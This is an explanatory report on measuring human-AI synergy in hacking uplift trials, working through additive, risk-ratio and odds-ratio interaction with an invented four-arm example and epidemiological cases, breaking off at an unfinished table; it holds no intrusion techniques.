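# Additive and multiplicative measures of human-AI synergy in hacking trials

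## A hacking trial with four arms, and three ways to read it

Hacking trials are experiments in which people, AI systems, or people using AI systems try to break into computer systems built for the purpose, while researchers count how often each succeeds. AI developers and governments use the results to judge how much an AI system would help a real attacker. Some of these trials also bear on synergy, which occurs when a human *operator* (the person who carries out or directs an intrusion attempt) and an AI *agent* (a system that plans and executes steps of the attempt by itself) achieve more together than expected from their separate contributions. Statisticians study this question as "interaction", and epidemiologists have argued for decades over how to measure it when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether a disease or a break-in occurs.

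This report's running example is an invented trial, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. An unskilled person with ordinary tools got into the test system in 5% of attempts, a skilled operator in 20%, an agent in 30%, and the skilled operator and the agent together in 60%. Two analysts calculate correctly from these results but reach opposite conclusions. The first subtracts success rates and reports positive synergy, because the team's rate is 15 percentage points higher than adding the separate effects would give. The second runs a logistic regression, the usual statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, and reports negative synergy, because the team's odds of success are only 74% of what multiplying the separate effects would give.

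### What the trials measure

The usual template is the *human uplift study*. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, define it as a study of how much access to an AI system changes human performance on a task, relative to a control group. Despite the name, some of these studies find no improvement. They interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 such studies, in fields from biology to cybersecurity. All but one were randomised controlled trials with at least two arms (groups working under different conditions). Typically one arm had a large language model and the other did not.

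Comparing two arms, people with AI access and people without it, measures only the difference that access made to those people. It does not measure what the AI system would have done alone, so it cannot show whether people and AI together achieved anything beyond what each could achieve separately.

Researchers usually score the outcome of a hacking trial as a success or a failure. Much of the testing uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, that can be reached only if the attack works. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of these challenges to their explicit objectives, their reproducibility and the ease of verifying success. According to *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), recent studies typically score security agents as pass or fail based on whether they recover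 the flag.

Some studies use finer scores than success or failure. Doria and colleagues awarded up to seven points for how well a human or an agent had understood a program, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) gives agents partial credit for unfinished challenges. *CTFExplorer* (2026) argues that success-only scoring hides a lot, such as how long an agent persists with a wrong hypothesis.

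The choice of outcome measure can change who comes out ahead. Yu and colleagues ran an open-ended test in which 40 participants each had eight hours to attack a simulated company network. Experts awarded points for each security weakness a participant demonstrated, and the total was the participant's score. The 20 participants with a language model averaged about 66 points and the 20 without one about 27, while a single run of the same model working autonomously scored 76. By score, the autonomous model looks at least as good as the assisted humans, but it never got a foothold on any machine in the internal network, where 13 of the 20 assisted participants and 3 of the 20 unassisted ones obtained at least one finding. The threshold for success also matters. All 40 participants broke into the internet-facing outer zone, so counting that as success would have shown no difference between the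 two groups.

Here, each attempt either compromises the system or does not. Epidemiologists call the probability of such a yes-or-no outcome the *risk*, so in a hacking trial the risk is the success rate.

### The four arms

A trial needs every combination of skilled operator and agent, present or absent, to separate their contributions. Each success rate has two subscripts, the first for the operator and the second for the agent, where 1 means present and 0 means absent.

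| | Conventional scanner | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Unskilled operator** | p00 = 5% (reference arm) | p01 = 30% (agent only) |
| **Skilled operator** | p10 = 20% (operator only) | p11 = 60% (team) |

In the reference arm, which has neither a skilled operator nor an agent, an unskilled person runs a conventional vulnerability scanner, a program that checks a system against a list of known flaws. This is occasionally enough to break in. If the reference arm never succeeded, some of the ratios below would be undefined. In the agent-only arm, the unskilled person does little more than start the agent.

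An uplift estimate is always relative to the tools that the control group had, so the choice of what the reference arm contains affects every number that follows. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that control groups vary widely, with some getting basic internet search and others getting human experts or alternative software. If the invented trial had taken away the scanner, p00 would presumably be lower and each separate effect larger.

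Agent-only arms have lately become more informative. In a trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), participants almost never completed the harder challenges, even with help from 2025 chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to agents available in April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour with minimal human oversight. This comparison was added afterwards, though, and the agents and earlier participants were not randomly assigned to arms of one trial. In December 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten AISI's most difficult cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. They did so autonomously, and the range had no planted attack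 path, as Zorz (2026) noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

Trials tend to lack the reference arm, which supplies p00. Yu and colleagues tested humans alone, humans with a model, and the model alone in a single run. They concluded that humans and the model together can make progress that neither easily makes alone, which may well be right for their network. Without p00, however, we can't calculate any of the interaction measures defined below from their data.

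### Measuring one effect

The agent raises an unskilled operator's success rate from 5% to 30%. There are three common ways to express this effect.

The *risk difference* is one success rate minus the other: 30 − 5 = 25 percentage points.

The *risk ratio* is one success rate divided by the other. Here it is 30 / 5 = 6, so attempts succeed six times as often with the agent.

The *odds* of success are the success rate divided by the failure rate. At a success rate of 30%, they are 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, and at 5% they are 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.053. The *odds ratio* is the first divided by the second, which is 8.14.

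By the same arithmetic, the skilled operator working without the agent has a risk difference of 15 percentage points, a risk ratio of 4 and an odds ratio of 4.75 compared with the reference arm. The team has a risk difference of 55 points, a risk ratio of 12 and an odds ratio of 28.5 compared with the same arm.

### Measuring interaction

Each of these measures implies a rule for combining effects, and interaction is the departure from that rule. The definitions here follow VanderWeele and Knol's *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a standard guide for epidemiologists.

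*Additive interaction* is the joint risk difference minus the sum of the separate ones. The team gains 55 points over the reference arm, and the separate gains of 15 and 25 points add up to 40, so the remainder is 15 points. Written out in success rates:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 60 − 20 − 30 + 5 = **+15 points**

The final term adds p00 back because subtracting both single-factor rates removes the reference rate twice. The interaction is positive if the result is above zero and negative if it is below.

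*Risk-ratio interaction* is the joint risk ratio divided by the product of the separate ones:

12 / (4 × 6) = **0.50**

*Odds-ratio interaction* does the same with odds ratios:

28.5 / (4.75 × 8.14) = **0.74**

These two measures are both called *multiplicative interaction*. Their neutral value is 1, with positive interaction above it and negative interaction below. The second analyst's regression gave the logarithm of 0.74, about −0.3, rather than 0.74 itself. This is because logistic regression adds effects on the scale of *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, so its term for the combination of operator and agent is the logarithm of the odds-ratio interaction.

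It may help to turn the three measures round and ask what success rate the team would have had with no interaction.

| Rule for combining the separate effects | Team's success rate under the rule | Interaction, given the actual 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Add the risk differences | 45% | +15 points |
| Multiply the risk ratios | 120% | 0.50 |
| Multiply the odds ratios | 67% | 0.74 |

The actual 60% lies above 45% and below 67%, and that is the whole of the disagreement between the two analysts. They observed the same team and compared it with different expectations. (The 120% is not a misprint. Nothing in the multiplication of risk ratios stops the product at certainty.)

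The same pattern can occur in real data. In lung cancer data that VanderWeele and Knol analyze, smoking and asbestos exposure show positive additive interaction but negative multiplicative interaction, with a risk-ratio interaction of 0.78 and an odds-ratio interaction of 0.80.

"Synergy" can also mean that the pair outperforms either member alone, as it does in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). The invented team passes that test easily, at 60% against 30%. Assuming that operator and agent succeed or fail independently gives yet another expected rate.

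### Skill that researchers assign and skill they only observe

So far, the operator's skill and the agent have both been treated as factors that the trial staff control. Suppose that for every attempt in the invented trial, the staff randomly choose whether the operator comes from a skilled or an unskilled pool, and whether that person gets the agent or the scanner. Both factors are then interventions, and comparing the four arms measures interaction in the strict sense.

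Most trials cannot randomise skill, or do not try. They recruit people with whatever skill they have, randomise AI access among them, and compare its effect across skill levels. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, uses the term *effect modification* when the effect of one intervention varies across groups that differ in a second variable on which nobody has intervened. The arithmetic is the same. In the running example, the agent adds 25 points for unskilled operators and 40 for skilled ones, so the difference is still 15 points.

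The gap then supports a different causal claim. VanderWeele gives the example of a drug trial in which the drug's effect differs by hair colour. Hair colour doesn't affect the outcome, but it is correlated with a gene that does. Knowing a patient's hair colour therefore helps predict how well the drug will work, but dyeing the patient's hair wouldn't change the drug's effect. Randomising the drug does not remove this problem, because the trial does not randomise hair colour.

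RAND's trial for AISI is one such case. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave half of 157 participants access to AI tools and sorted all participants into tiers by prior skill. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Taken at face value, that is effect modification of −13 points on the additive scale, although the uplift estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant. Even if the result were firm, its cause would be unclear, because technical participants may also differ from novices in persistence or in how well they use chatbots. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that proficiency with chatbots makes a large difference to measured uplift. The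 gap between tiers therefore shows which participants gained most from AI access, but not how the novices' gain would change if they took a course in network security.

VanderWeele shows that, in the common case, the two concepts coincide if skill precedes AI access and researchers have measured and held constant everything else that influences both skill and success. This is difficult in a hacking trial. Assigning operators at random avoids the difficulty, but each assignment brings in a whole person, so the trial measures the effect of putting a skilled person at the keyboard, including the effects of that person's habits and patience.

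An open competition lacks even the first randomisation. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers a contest between 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents. The AI teams' advantage in solve rate shrank from 3.2 times across all participants to 1.69 times among the top 5 percent. These ratios combine the effect of using agents with the effects of any other differences between the two groups of teams.

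### What hangs on the answer

The choice of scale affects how much credit the combination of operator and agent gets. The invented team beats the reference arm by 55 points. On the additive scale, 15 of those points come from the skilled operator, 25 from the agent and 15, more than a quarter of the total, from their combination. On the odds-ratio scale, the combination gets no credit, because the separate effects already predict a better result than the team achieved.

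The choice of scale also affects forecasts for untested pairings. For example, a cheaper agent might succeed in 10% of attempts with an unskilled operator but not yet have been tried with a skilled one. The first analyst starts from the reference rate of 5% and adds 15 points for the operator, 5 for the new agent and 15 for the synergy found in the earlier trial, which gives a forecast of 40%. The second analyst multiplies the reference odds by the odds ratios for the operator and the new agent, and by the earlier trial's interaction of 0.74, which gives 28%. Only a new trial could show which forecast is closer.

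Judgments about risk can also depend on the measure. A safety reviewer may want to know whether the agent is more dangerous in skilled or unskilled hands. The agent raises the skilled operator's success rate by 40 percentage points and the unskilled operator's by 25, but it multiplies the skilled operator's odds of success by 6 and the unskilled operator's by 8.1. A reviewer who looks only at percentage points might concentrate on keeping the agent away from experienced criminals, while one who looks only at odds might worry most about newcomers.

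## When the scales disagree, and why yes-or-no outcomes make it common

If three arms of the running example stay at 5%, 20% and 30% and only the team's success rate varies, the two analysts will disagree about any team rate between 45%, where additive interaction is zero, and 67.1%, where odds-ratio interaction is neutral. This range is 22 percentage points wide and includes the invented team's 60%.

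The risk-ratio interaction would be neutral only if the team broke in 120% of the time, which is impossible. Even a team that broke in every time would have an interaction of 0.83, so the results from the other three arms are enough to show that the risk-ratio interaction is negative.

### Adding against multiplying

Some of this follows from algebra alone. If there is no risk-ratio interaction, the team's rate is p10 × p01 / p00. Putting that into the formula for additive interaction gives

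p10 × p01 / p00 − p10 − p01 + p00 = (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) / p00

When operator and agent each raise the success rate, both brackets are positive, so additive interaction must be positive. By the same algebra, if additive interaction is zero, the team's rate is below the product and risk-ratio interaction is negative. Katsoulis and Bamia (2020), in *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, give the general rule. When both factors raise the risk, a joint effect that is multiplicative or stronger is always more than additive, and one that is additive or weaker is always less than multiplicative. If the agent lowered an unskilled person's success rate, one bracket would be negative and the sign would flip.

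VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with two small invented tables. In the first, rates of 2%, 4%, 5% and 10% give a risk-ratio interaction of exactly 1 and an additive interaction of +3 points. Changing the 4% to 7% reduces the additive interaction to zero and the risk-ratio interaction to 0.57. If both factors affect the outcome at all, they must interact on at least one of these two scales, so VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding interaction on "some scale" is relatively uninteresting. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* similarly argues that any non-linear rescaling of a measured trait with purely additive causes creates interactions, which a large enough study will detect. If a hacking trial reports "an interaction" without naming the scale, readers therefore learn little more than that operator and agent both affected the outcome.

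Joint effects that fall between the additive and multiplicative predictions are not unusual. *Power for tests of interaction* sets out ten scenarios meant to cover the range epidemiologists typically meet, and in two of them the joint effect falls between the two predictions. The same is true of the asbestos and smoking data.

### Odds ratios and the 50% mark

The relation between additive and odds-ratio interaction is less simple, because the same odds ratio is worth a different number of percentage points depending on where it starts. Here is what quadrupling the odds does:

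| Starting success rate | Rate after quadrupling the odds | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% | 12.4 |
| 20% | 50% | 30 |
| 50% | 80% | 30 |
| 80% | 94.1% | 14.1 |
| 95% | 98.7% | 3.7 |

Success rate plotted against log-odds forms an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve. The curve is steepest at a success rate of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, and is symmetric about that point. A fixed increase in log-odds therefore adds the most percentage points when its midpoint is at 50%, and fewer the further its midpoint is from 50% in either direction.

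If there is no odds-ratio interaction, the agent raises the log-odds by the same amount for everyone. This step takes an unskilled operator from p00 to p01 and a skilled operator from p10 to p11. Additive interaction is the skilled operator's gain in percentage points minus the unskilled operator's. It is positive if the midpoint of the skilled operator's step is closer to 50% than the midpoint of the unskilled operator's step.

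L00, L10, L01 and L11 are the four log-odds. The midpoints are (L00 + L01)/2 for the unskilled operator and (L10 + L11)/2 for the skilled one. The skilled midpoint is higher because skill helps, and the higher of two numbers is closer to zero exactly when their sum is negative. The skilled midpoint is therefore closer to zero exactly when the four log-odds add up to less than zero. Without odds-ratio interaction, L00 + L11 equals L10 + L01, so the condition reduces to L00 + L11 < 0. Because the logistic curve is symmetric, this is equivalent to p00 + p11 < 1.

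When both factors help and there is no odds-ratio interaction, additive interaction is positive if p00 + p11 is below 1, zero if it is exactly 1, and negative if it is above 1. In the running example, the reference rate of 5% and the neutral team rate of 67.1% add up to 72.1%, so additive interaction at that team rate is positive, at +22 points.

One version of the rule needs no data from the team. Since L10 + L01 equals L00 + L11, researchers can add the operator-only and agent-only rates instead. If these total less than 100%, as 20% and 30% do, the two scales can disagree only as the two analysts did, with positive additive and negative odds-ratio interaction. If they total more than 100%, any disagreement goes the other way.

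At exactly 100% the two scales have the same neutral point. White and Elbourne (2005), in *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, came across such a case while discussing how to plan a trial of ultrasound scans for infants with suspected hip problems. They supposed that scanning would cut the treatment rate from 95% to 70% in one group, and asked what it would do in a group that started at 30%. An equal risk difference and an equal odds ratio both predict a fall to 5%. White and Elbourne put the match down to coincidence, but it follows from the symmetry, because 70 and 30 add up to 100, as do 95 and 5. Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, point out this exception: two factors can both have effects and still show no interaction in either risk differences or odds ratios. (There is still interaction in risk ratios, as VanderWeele and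 Knol's result requires.)

### Near the ceiling and near the floor

An unskilled person with a scanner might break into an easier target half the time. Suppose the operator alone and the agent alone each succeed in 80% of attempts, and the team succeeds in 95%. Additive interaction is 95 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −15 percentage points. The odds are 1, 4, 4 and 19, so odds-ratio interaction is 19 / (4 × 4) = 1.19, which is positive because it is above 1. The analysts' conclusions are therefore the reverse of their earlier ones.

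For additive interaction to be zero here, the team would have to succeed in 110% of attempts. The operator and the agent each gained 30 points over the reference arm, which left only 20 points for the team to gain over either one. Because of this ceiling effect, the team could not have shown positive additive interaction however well it worked. Odds have no upper limit, and the team did cut the failure rate from 20% to 5%. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether that is synergy, because the answer depends on what the odds mean.

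The ultrasound trial that White and Elbourne discussed shows how much a ceiling can matter with real patients. Among infants whose doctors strongly suspected a hip problem, 97% of those without ultrasound had some treatment, against 68% of those with it. Among infants under moderate suspicion, the figures were 32% and 28%. If the effect had been the same in both groups, the 32% would have fallen to 23% by the risk ratio, 4.1% by the risk difference, or 3.5% by the odds ratio. Only the risk ratio's 23% is close to the observed 28%, so the test for interaction was not significant for risk ratios (P = 0.14) but was highly significant for both risk differences and odds ratios (P < 0.001).

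The same trial also counted surgery, which only 7% to 8% of infants had. For that outcome, the interaction tests gave similar P values on all the scales, between 0.29 and 0.35. White and Elbourne's explanation is that the choice of measure matters most when the groups' underlying risks differ markedly. A trial that compares skilled with unskilled operators is likely to have such groups.

When success is rare in every arm, the failure rate is close to 1, so odds are almost the same as risks, and risk ratios and odds ratios nearly agree. Additive interaction can still have the opposite direction. Shannin and Brumback give an example from data on melanoma and bankruptcy, in which every yearly risk is below 1%. Melanoma patients aged 20 to 34 had a bankruptcy risk 0.45 percentage points above that of comparable people without the disease, while for patients in their eighties the difference was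 0.10 points. The risk ratio, however, was higher for the older patients, at 3.1 compared with 2.2 for the younger ones. Shannin and Brumback also ran a simulation with all four risks drawn at random from below 10%. Risk ratios and odds ratios disagreed about the direction of interaction in about 0.2% of cases, while risk differences and odds ratios disagreed in about 8.5%.

### Counting break-ins or counting failures

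Risk ratios for yes-or-no outcomes also depend on which outcome is counted. An attacker might count successful attempts and a defender might count failed ones, and the two ratios can lead to opposite conclusions even though the counts contain the same information.

In the running example, the agent multiplies the unskilled operator's success rate by 6 and the skilled operator's by only 3, so it seems to help the unskilled operator more. But it cuts the unskilled operator's failure rate by about a quarter, from 95% to 70%, and the skilled operator's by half, from 80% to 40%. By that measure, it helps the skilled operator more. Risk differences and odds ratios avoid this problem because switching from success to failure only changes the sign of a risk difference and inverts an odds ratio, so comparisons between groups stay the same.

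Comparing the risk ratios for success and for failure is a useful test. Shannin and Brumback proved that if both show the same direction of interaction, so do the risk difference, the odds ratio and the cumulative hazard ratios, which compare the total hazard built up over the study period.

The proof for odds ratios is short. An odds ratio is the ratio of success rates multiplied by the inverted ratio of failure rates, so odds-ratio interaction is the product of the two corresponding interactions. In the running example the interaction for success is 0.50. For failure, inverted so that values above 1 again mean positive interaction, it is

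(0.80 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.95) = 1.47

and 0.50 × 1.47 = 0.74, the figure from the second analyst's regression. If both parts are above 1, their product must be too, and likewise below 1.

Each measure is neutral at a particular team success rate, and two measures disagree only if the team's actual rate lies between their neutral points. Let d stand for (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00), which is 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 in the running example. The neutral point for success ratios is d / p00, or 75 percentage points, above the additive one (the neutral point for risk differences). The neutral point for failure ratios is d / (1 − p00), or 3.9 percentage points, below it. The additive neutral point is always between the other two, so whenever the two ratio measures agree, the additive measure agrees with them.

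For the running example this gives the following map:

| Team's success rate | Failure ratio | Additive | Odds ratio | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 41.1% | negative | negative | negative | negative |
| 41.1% to 45% | positive | negative | negative | negative |
| 45% to 67.1% | positive | positive | negative | negative |
| 67.1% to 100% | positive | positive | positive | negative |

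Anyone with four success rates can use the theorem as a two-line check:

1. Is p11 × p00 above or below p10 × p01?
2. Is (1 − p10) × (1 − p01) above or below (1 − p11) × (1 − p00)?

If both answers are "above", the interaction is positive on every scale discussed here, and if both are "below", it is negative on all of them. If the answers are mixed, the scales disagree, so anyone claiming synergy has to state which scale they used. The running example is mixed, since 0.03 is below 0.06 and 0.56 is above 0.38. Had the team succeeded in only 35% of attempts, both answers would have been "below", and the two analysts would have agreed. The check does not account for sampling error in the four rates.

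If all four risks are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the result is mixed exactly one time in six. The figure fell to 6.7% when Shannin and Brumback instead made the risks with and without treatment tend to resemble each other, as they usually do in medicine. They warn that evenly spread, independent risks are unrealistic, and neither figure is a forecast for hacking trials. With the running example's three other arms, any team rate above 41.1% gives a mixed result. This is largely because the reference rate, p00, is low, and d is divided by it to find the neutral point for success ratios. A mixed result is hard to avoid when the reference arm rarely succeeds and the operator and agent each help a good deal, which is what many designers of hacking trials would hope for.

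These disagreements can be large. Shannin and Brumback compare death rates among people with COVID-19 in Italy and Mexico in June 2020. The rates were 0.9% in Italy and 7.5% in Mexico for people in their forties, and 10.6% and 25.3% for people in their sixties. In percentage points, the gap between the countries was more than twice as large for the older group (14.7 against 6.6), but the risk ratio was more than three times as large for the younger group (8.3 against 2.4). Shannin and Brumback ignored other differences between the countries, such as how widely each tested, so the example illustrates the arithmetic and isn't a finding about healthcare.

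### Interactions that no rescaling removes

Some interactions have the same sign on every scale because one factor's effect changes direction when the other is present. Consider another invented trial, in which the reference arm succeeds in 5% of attempts, the skilled operator in 20%, the agent in 60% and the team in 50%. Skill raises the success rate from 5% to 20% without the agent but lowers it from 60% to 50% with the agent, perhaps because skilled operators wrongly overrule it. The interaction is negative on all three scales, at −25 points on the additive scale, 0.21 as a risk ratio and 0.14 as an odds ratio, where ratios below 1 are negative.

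Any other scale that keeps the rates in order would also show negative interaction, because skill raises the rate from 5% to 20% without the agent but lowers it from 60% to 50% with the agent. This is called a *crossover* or *qualitative* interaction.

The running example has no such protection. Scoring its four rates of 5%, 20%, 30% and 60% as 0, 1, 2 and 3 preserves their order but makes the interaction 3 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 0. Scoring the team 4 instead would make the interaction positive, and scoring it 2.5 would make it negative. These scores are arbitrary, but someone who rejects them needs a reason to prefer another scale.

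Psychologists met this problem in experiments on memory. In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined testing people's recall after 5 and 20 seconds under two conditions, with the proportion of correct answers falling faster in one condition than in the other. People in that condition may not be forgetting faster, because the proportion correct is only an indicator of the quality of the stored memory, and nobody knows exactly how one translates into the other. Loftus drew four possible curves relating them. With two of the curves, memory quality fell faster in that condition. With another it fell equally fast in both, and with the last it fell more slowly. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2012) call crossover interactions "nonremovable" and all others "removable" by a change of scale.

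Loftus also showed that knowing the general shape of the curve can help. If the success rate rises with diminishing returns all the way up, an interaction in which the gap between conditions widens at higher success rates must also exist in the underlying quantity. The running example has this kind of interaction, since the agent's advantage grows from 25 points to 40 as the rates rise. But Loftus found that only crossovers can be interpreted if the curve is S-shaped, with returns that increase at the bottom and diminish at the top. The same is true when we know only that the curve rises. How to interpret the +15 points therefore depends on whether hacking success has diminishing returns from the start or only after some initial threshold of competence.

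A crossover can be easy to miss on a graph. In the invented trial with a crossover, the lines for operators with and without the agent never meet when skill is on the horizontal axis, because the agent helps both kinds of operator. The crossing appears only when the chart puts the agent's presence on the horizontal axis and draws a line for each kind of operator. Loftus counts an interaction as a crossover if the lines cross in either layout.

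The sizes of the effects also help show which of them depend on the scale. A two-by-two analysis of variance yields an average effect for each factor and one effect for their interaction. In *Buy three but get only two*, Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) argue that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. In the running example, the average effects are 22.5 points for skill and 32.5 for the agent. The interaction, which this analysis scales to half of the additive figure, is 7.5 points, so by this test it is the uninterpretable effect. In the crossover trial, the interaction is 12.5 points in size and the average effect of skill is only 2.5, so the average benefit of skill depends on the scale, while the interaction does not. Averaging ratios of failure rates instead of percentage points turns that benefit into a slight harm, with failure about 3% more common among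 skilled operators.

Crossovers also affect practical decisions. VanderWeele and Knol describe a comparison of two breast cancer therapies, one with the drug tamoxifen and one without. The therapy without tamoxifen did better among patients under 50 with low levels of the progesterone receptor, a protein that some tumours carry, and the therapy with tamoxifen did better among everyone else, so doctors would not want to give everyone tamoxifen even if they had enough for everyone. When a treatment helps every group, the differences between groups matter mainly for deciding who gets it first.

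### What counts as one success

So far each attempt has counted separately. A trial might instead give every participant ten attempts and record a success if any of them works, which may be closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, where p is the chance on a single attempt. For the running example this makes an enormous difference:

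| Attempts allowed | Reference | Operator only | Agent only | Team | Additive interaction | Odds-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 30% | 60% | +15 points | 0.74 |
| 2 | 9.8% | 36% | 51% | 84% | +7 points | 0.97 |
| 3 | 14.3% | 48.8% | 65.7% | 93.6% | −7 points | 1.33 |
| 10 | 40.1% | 89.3% | 97.2% | 99.99% | −46 points | 22 |

The operator, the agent and their cooperation are the same in every row. Yet both analysts reverse their conclusions when the number of attempts rises from two to three, which is also when the operator-only and agent-only rates begin to total more than 100%. With ten attempts, adding the separate effects would predict a team success rate of 146%, so additive interaction has to be negative. Multiplying the separate odds ratios predicts that the team will fail in about 1 in 430 series of ten attempts, but it actually fails in about 1 in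 9,500. That difference produces the multiplicative interaction of 22, though detecting it would take a trial with thousands of series.

Similarly, Shannin and Brumback note that extending the follow-up in a medical study can change which group appears to respond more strongly to a treatment, because more patients reach the outcome as time passes.

The failure ratio is more stable. The chance of failing ten independent attempts in a row is the single-attempt failure rate to the tenth power, so the interaction for failure rises from 1.47 to 1.47¹⁰, or about 48, and stays above 1 however many attempts the trial allows. The interaction for the cumulative hazard ratio doesn't change at all. The cumulative hazard is the negative logarithm of the failure rate, so ten attempts multiply it by ten in every arm, which leaves the ratios and their interaction of 0.59 the same. That interaction is below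 1 while the one for failure is above 1, so two measures can disagree even when the number of attempts doesn't affect the direction of either.

Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because an operator who misses a flaw once may well miss it again. If each participant either always or never got into a given system, ten attempts would succeed no more often than one, and every row of the table would match the first. Most trials presumably fall between full independence and this case. How much the interaction changes with more attempts then depends on how much each new attempt differs from the last, which researchers cannot determine from a trial that records only the final outcome.

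## Estimating the interaction, including when an arm never succeeds

So far we have treated the four success rates as known. A real trial yields counts, such as 12 break-ins in 20 attempts, so an analyst must estimate the rates and how much of any interaction could be due to chance. Most analysts use a regression, and the type they pick tends to determine which scale they report.

### The regression decides which measure the software prints

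The usual regressions for yes-or-no outcomes share one form:

g(p) = a + b × skill + c × agent + d × (skill × agent)

"Skill" is 1 for a skilled operator and 0 for an unskilled one, and "agent" is 1 with an AI agent and 0 without one, so the *product term* at the end affects only the team. Statisticians call g the link function. *Interaction in Theory and in Practice* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2023) explains that the choice of g determines which kind of interaction the coefficient d measures.

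| Regression | Adds effects to | d measures | d in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear risk model | success rate | additive interaction | +0.15 |
| Log-binomial | logarithm of success rate | log of risk-ratio interaction | −0.69 |
| Logistic | log-odds | log of odds-ratio interaction | −0.31 |

Each regression has four coefficients for four arms, so it reproduces the observed rates exactly. All three therefore fit equally well, and fit gives no reason to prefer one. Whitcomb and Naimi make the more general point that data and model fit cannot show which scale is appropriate. The exact fit also means that anyone who has the four proportions can calculate every measure, whichever regression the researchers ran.

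Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity*, ran all three regressions on data reconstructed from a study of about 91,500 workers. Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 workers were 11 among those exposed to neither smoking nor asbestos, 55 with asbestos alone, 121 with smoking alone and 602 with both. In the linear model, the interaction was 438 extra deaths per 100,000 (P = 0.0001). The other two models showed no evidence of an interaction (P = 0.96 in both), because the joint effect is almost exactly the product of the separate effects. Someone who saw only the logistic output might have concluded that smoking and asbestos do not interact.

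Logistic regression is nevertheless the default, and VanderWeele and Knol suspect that the reason is mostly convenience. Linear and log-binomial models often fail to converge on estimates when analysts adjust for other characteristics, such as an operator's years of experience, because nothing keeps the predicted rates between 0 and 1. Logistic predictions always stay in that range. Thompson and Zhao describe workarounds, such as fitting the linear model by least squares and correcting the standard errors. A trial that randomises both factors and adjusts for nothing avoids the problem, since adding and subtracting the four arms' success rates gives the linear model's estimate of the interaction.

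### Getting back to the additive scale

Some publications give only ratios. The *relative excess risk due to interaction*, or RERI, recovers the direction of additive interaction from them:

RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1

RR is the risk ratio of each arm to the reference arm. RERI is the additive interaction divided by the reference rate, p00, so the two always have the same sign. In the running example, RERI is 12 − 4 − 6 + 1 = 3, and multiplying it by the reference rate of 5% gives the additive interaction of 15 percentage points.

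The size of RERI is harder to interpret. If the unskilled person with a scanner had succeeded in 2.5% of attempts instead of 5%, additive interaction would have fallen to 12.5 points but RERI risen to 5. In an invented example from VanderWeele and Knol, two factors have an additive interaction of 2 points in both men and women, but RERI is 1 for men and 2 for women because the women's reference risk is half the men's. Comparing RERI between two hacking trials could therefore mislead unless their reference arms succeeded equally often.

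Using odds ratios in the formula is even riskier. It makes little difference when success is rare in every arm, but Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, found that the discrepancy depends on how common the outcome is, among other things. In the running example, odds ratios give a RERI of 16.6 instead of 3. They can also give the wrong sign. For the easier target discussed earlier, with rates of 50%, 80%, 80% and 95%, additive interaction is −15 points, but the odds-ratio version of RERI is 19 − 4 − 4 + 1 = +12.

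A better way to use a logistic model is to convert its predictions into success rates. The model's coefficients for the running example are −2.94 for the reference arm, +1.56 for skill, +2.10 for the agent and −0.31 for the product term. They add up to 0.41 for the team, which the formula 1 / (1 + e^−0.41) converts to a success rate of 60%. Doing the same for the other arms gives four rates to subtract. If the model also includes participant characteristics such as experience, the analyst predicts each participant's success rate under all four conditions, averages the rates for each condition and then subtracts the averages.

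A logistic model can be used to estimate additive interaction only if it includes the product term. Without that term, the model assumes that the odds-ratio interaction is exactly 1. Converting its predictions to probabilities will usually still produce some additive interaction, but the sign will come from the shape of the logistic curve and isn't evidence of how operator and agent work together.

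### How much could be chance

With independent attempts, the standard error of the additive interaction is

√[p00(1 − p00)/n00 + p10(1 − p10)/n10 + p01(1 − p01)/n01 + p11(1 − p11)/n11]

where each n is the number of attempts in that arm. For the odds-ratio interaction, the standard error applies to its logarithm:

√[sum over the four arms of (1/successes + 1/failures)]

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the odds-ratio interaction, the analyst calculates the interval on the log scale and then exponentiates its endpoints.

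With 20 attempts per arm, the running example's rates correspond to 1, 4, 6 and 12 successes. The standard error of the additive interaction is √0.0329, or 18 percentage points. The log-odds interaction is −0.31, with a standard error of √1.81, or 1.35. With 200 attempts per arm and the same success rates, both standard errors shrink by a factor of √10.

| Attempts per arm | Additive interaction (95% interval) | Odds-ratio interaction (95% interval) |
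|---|---|---|
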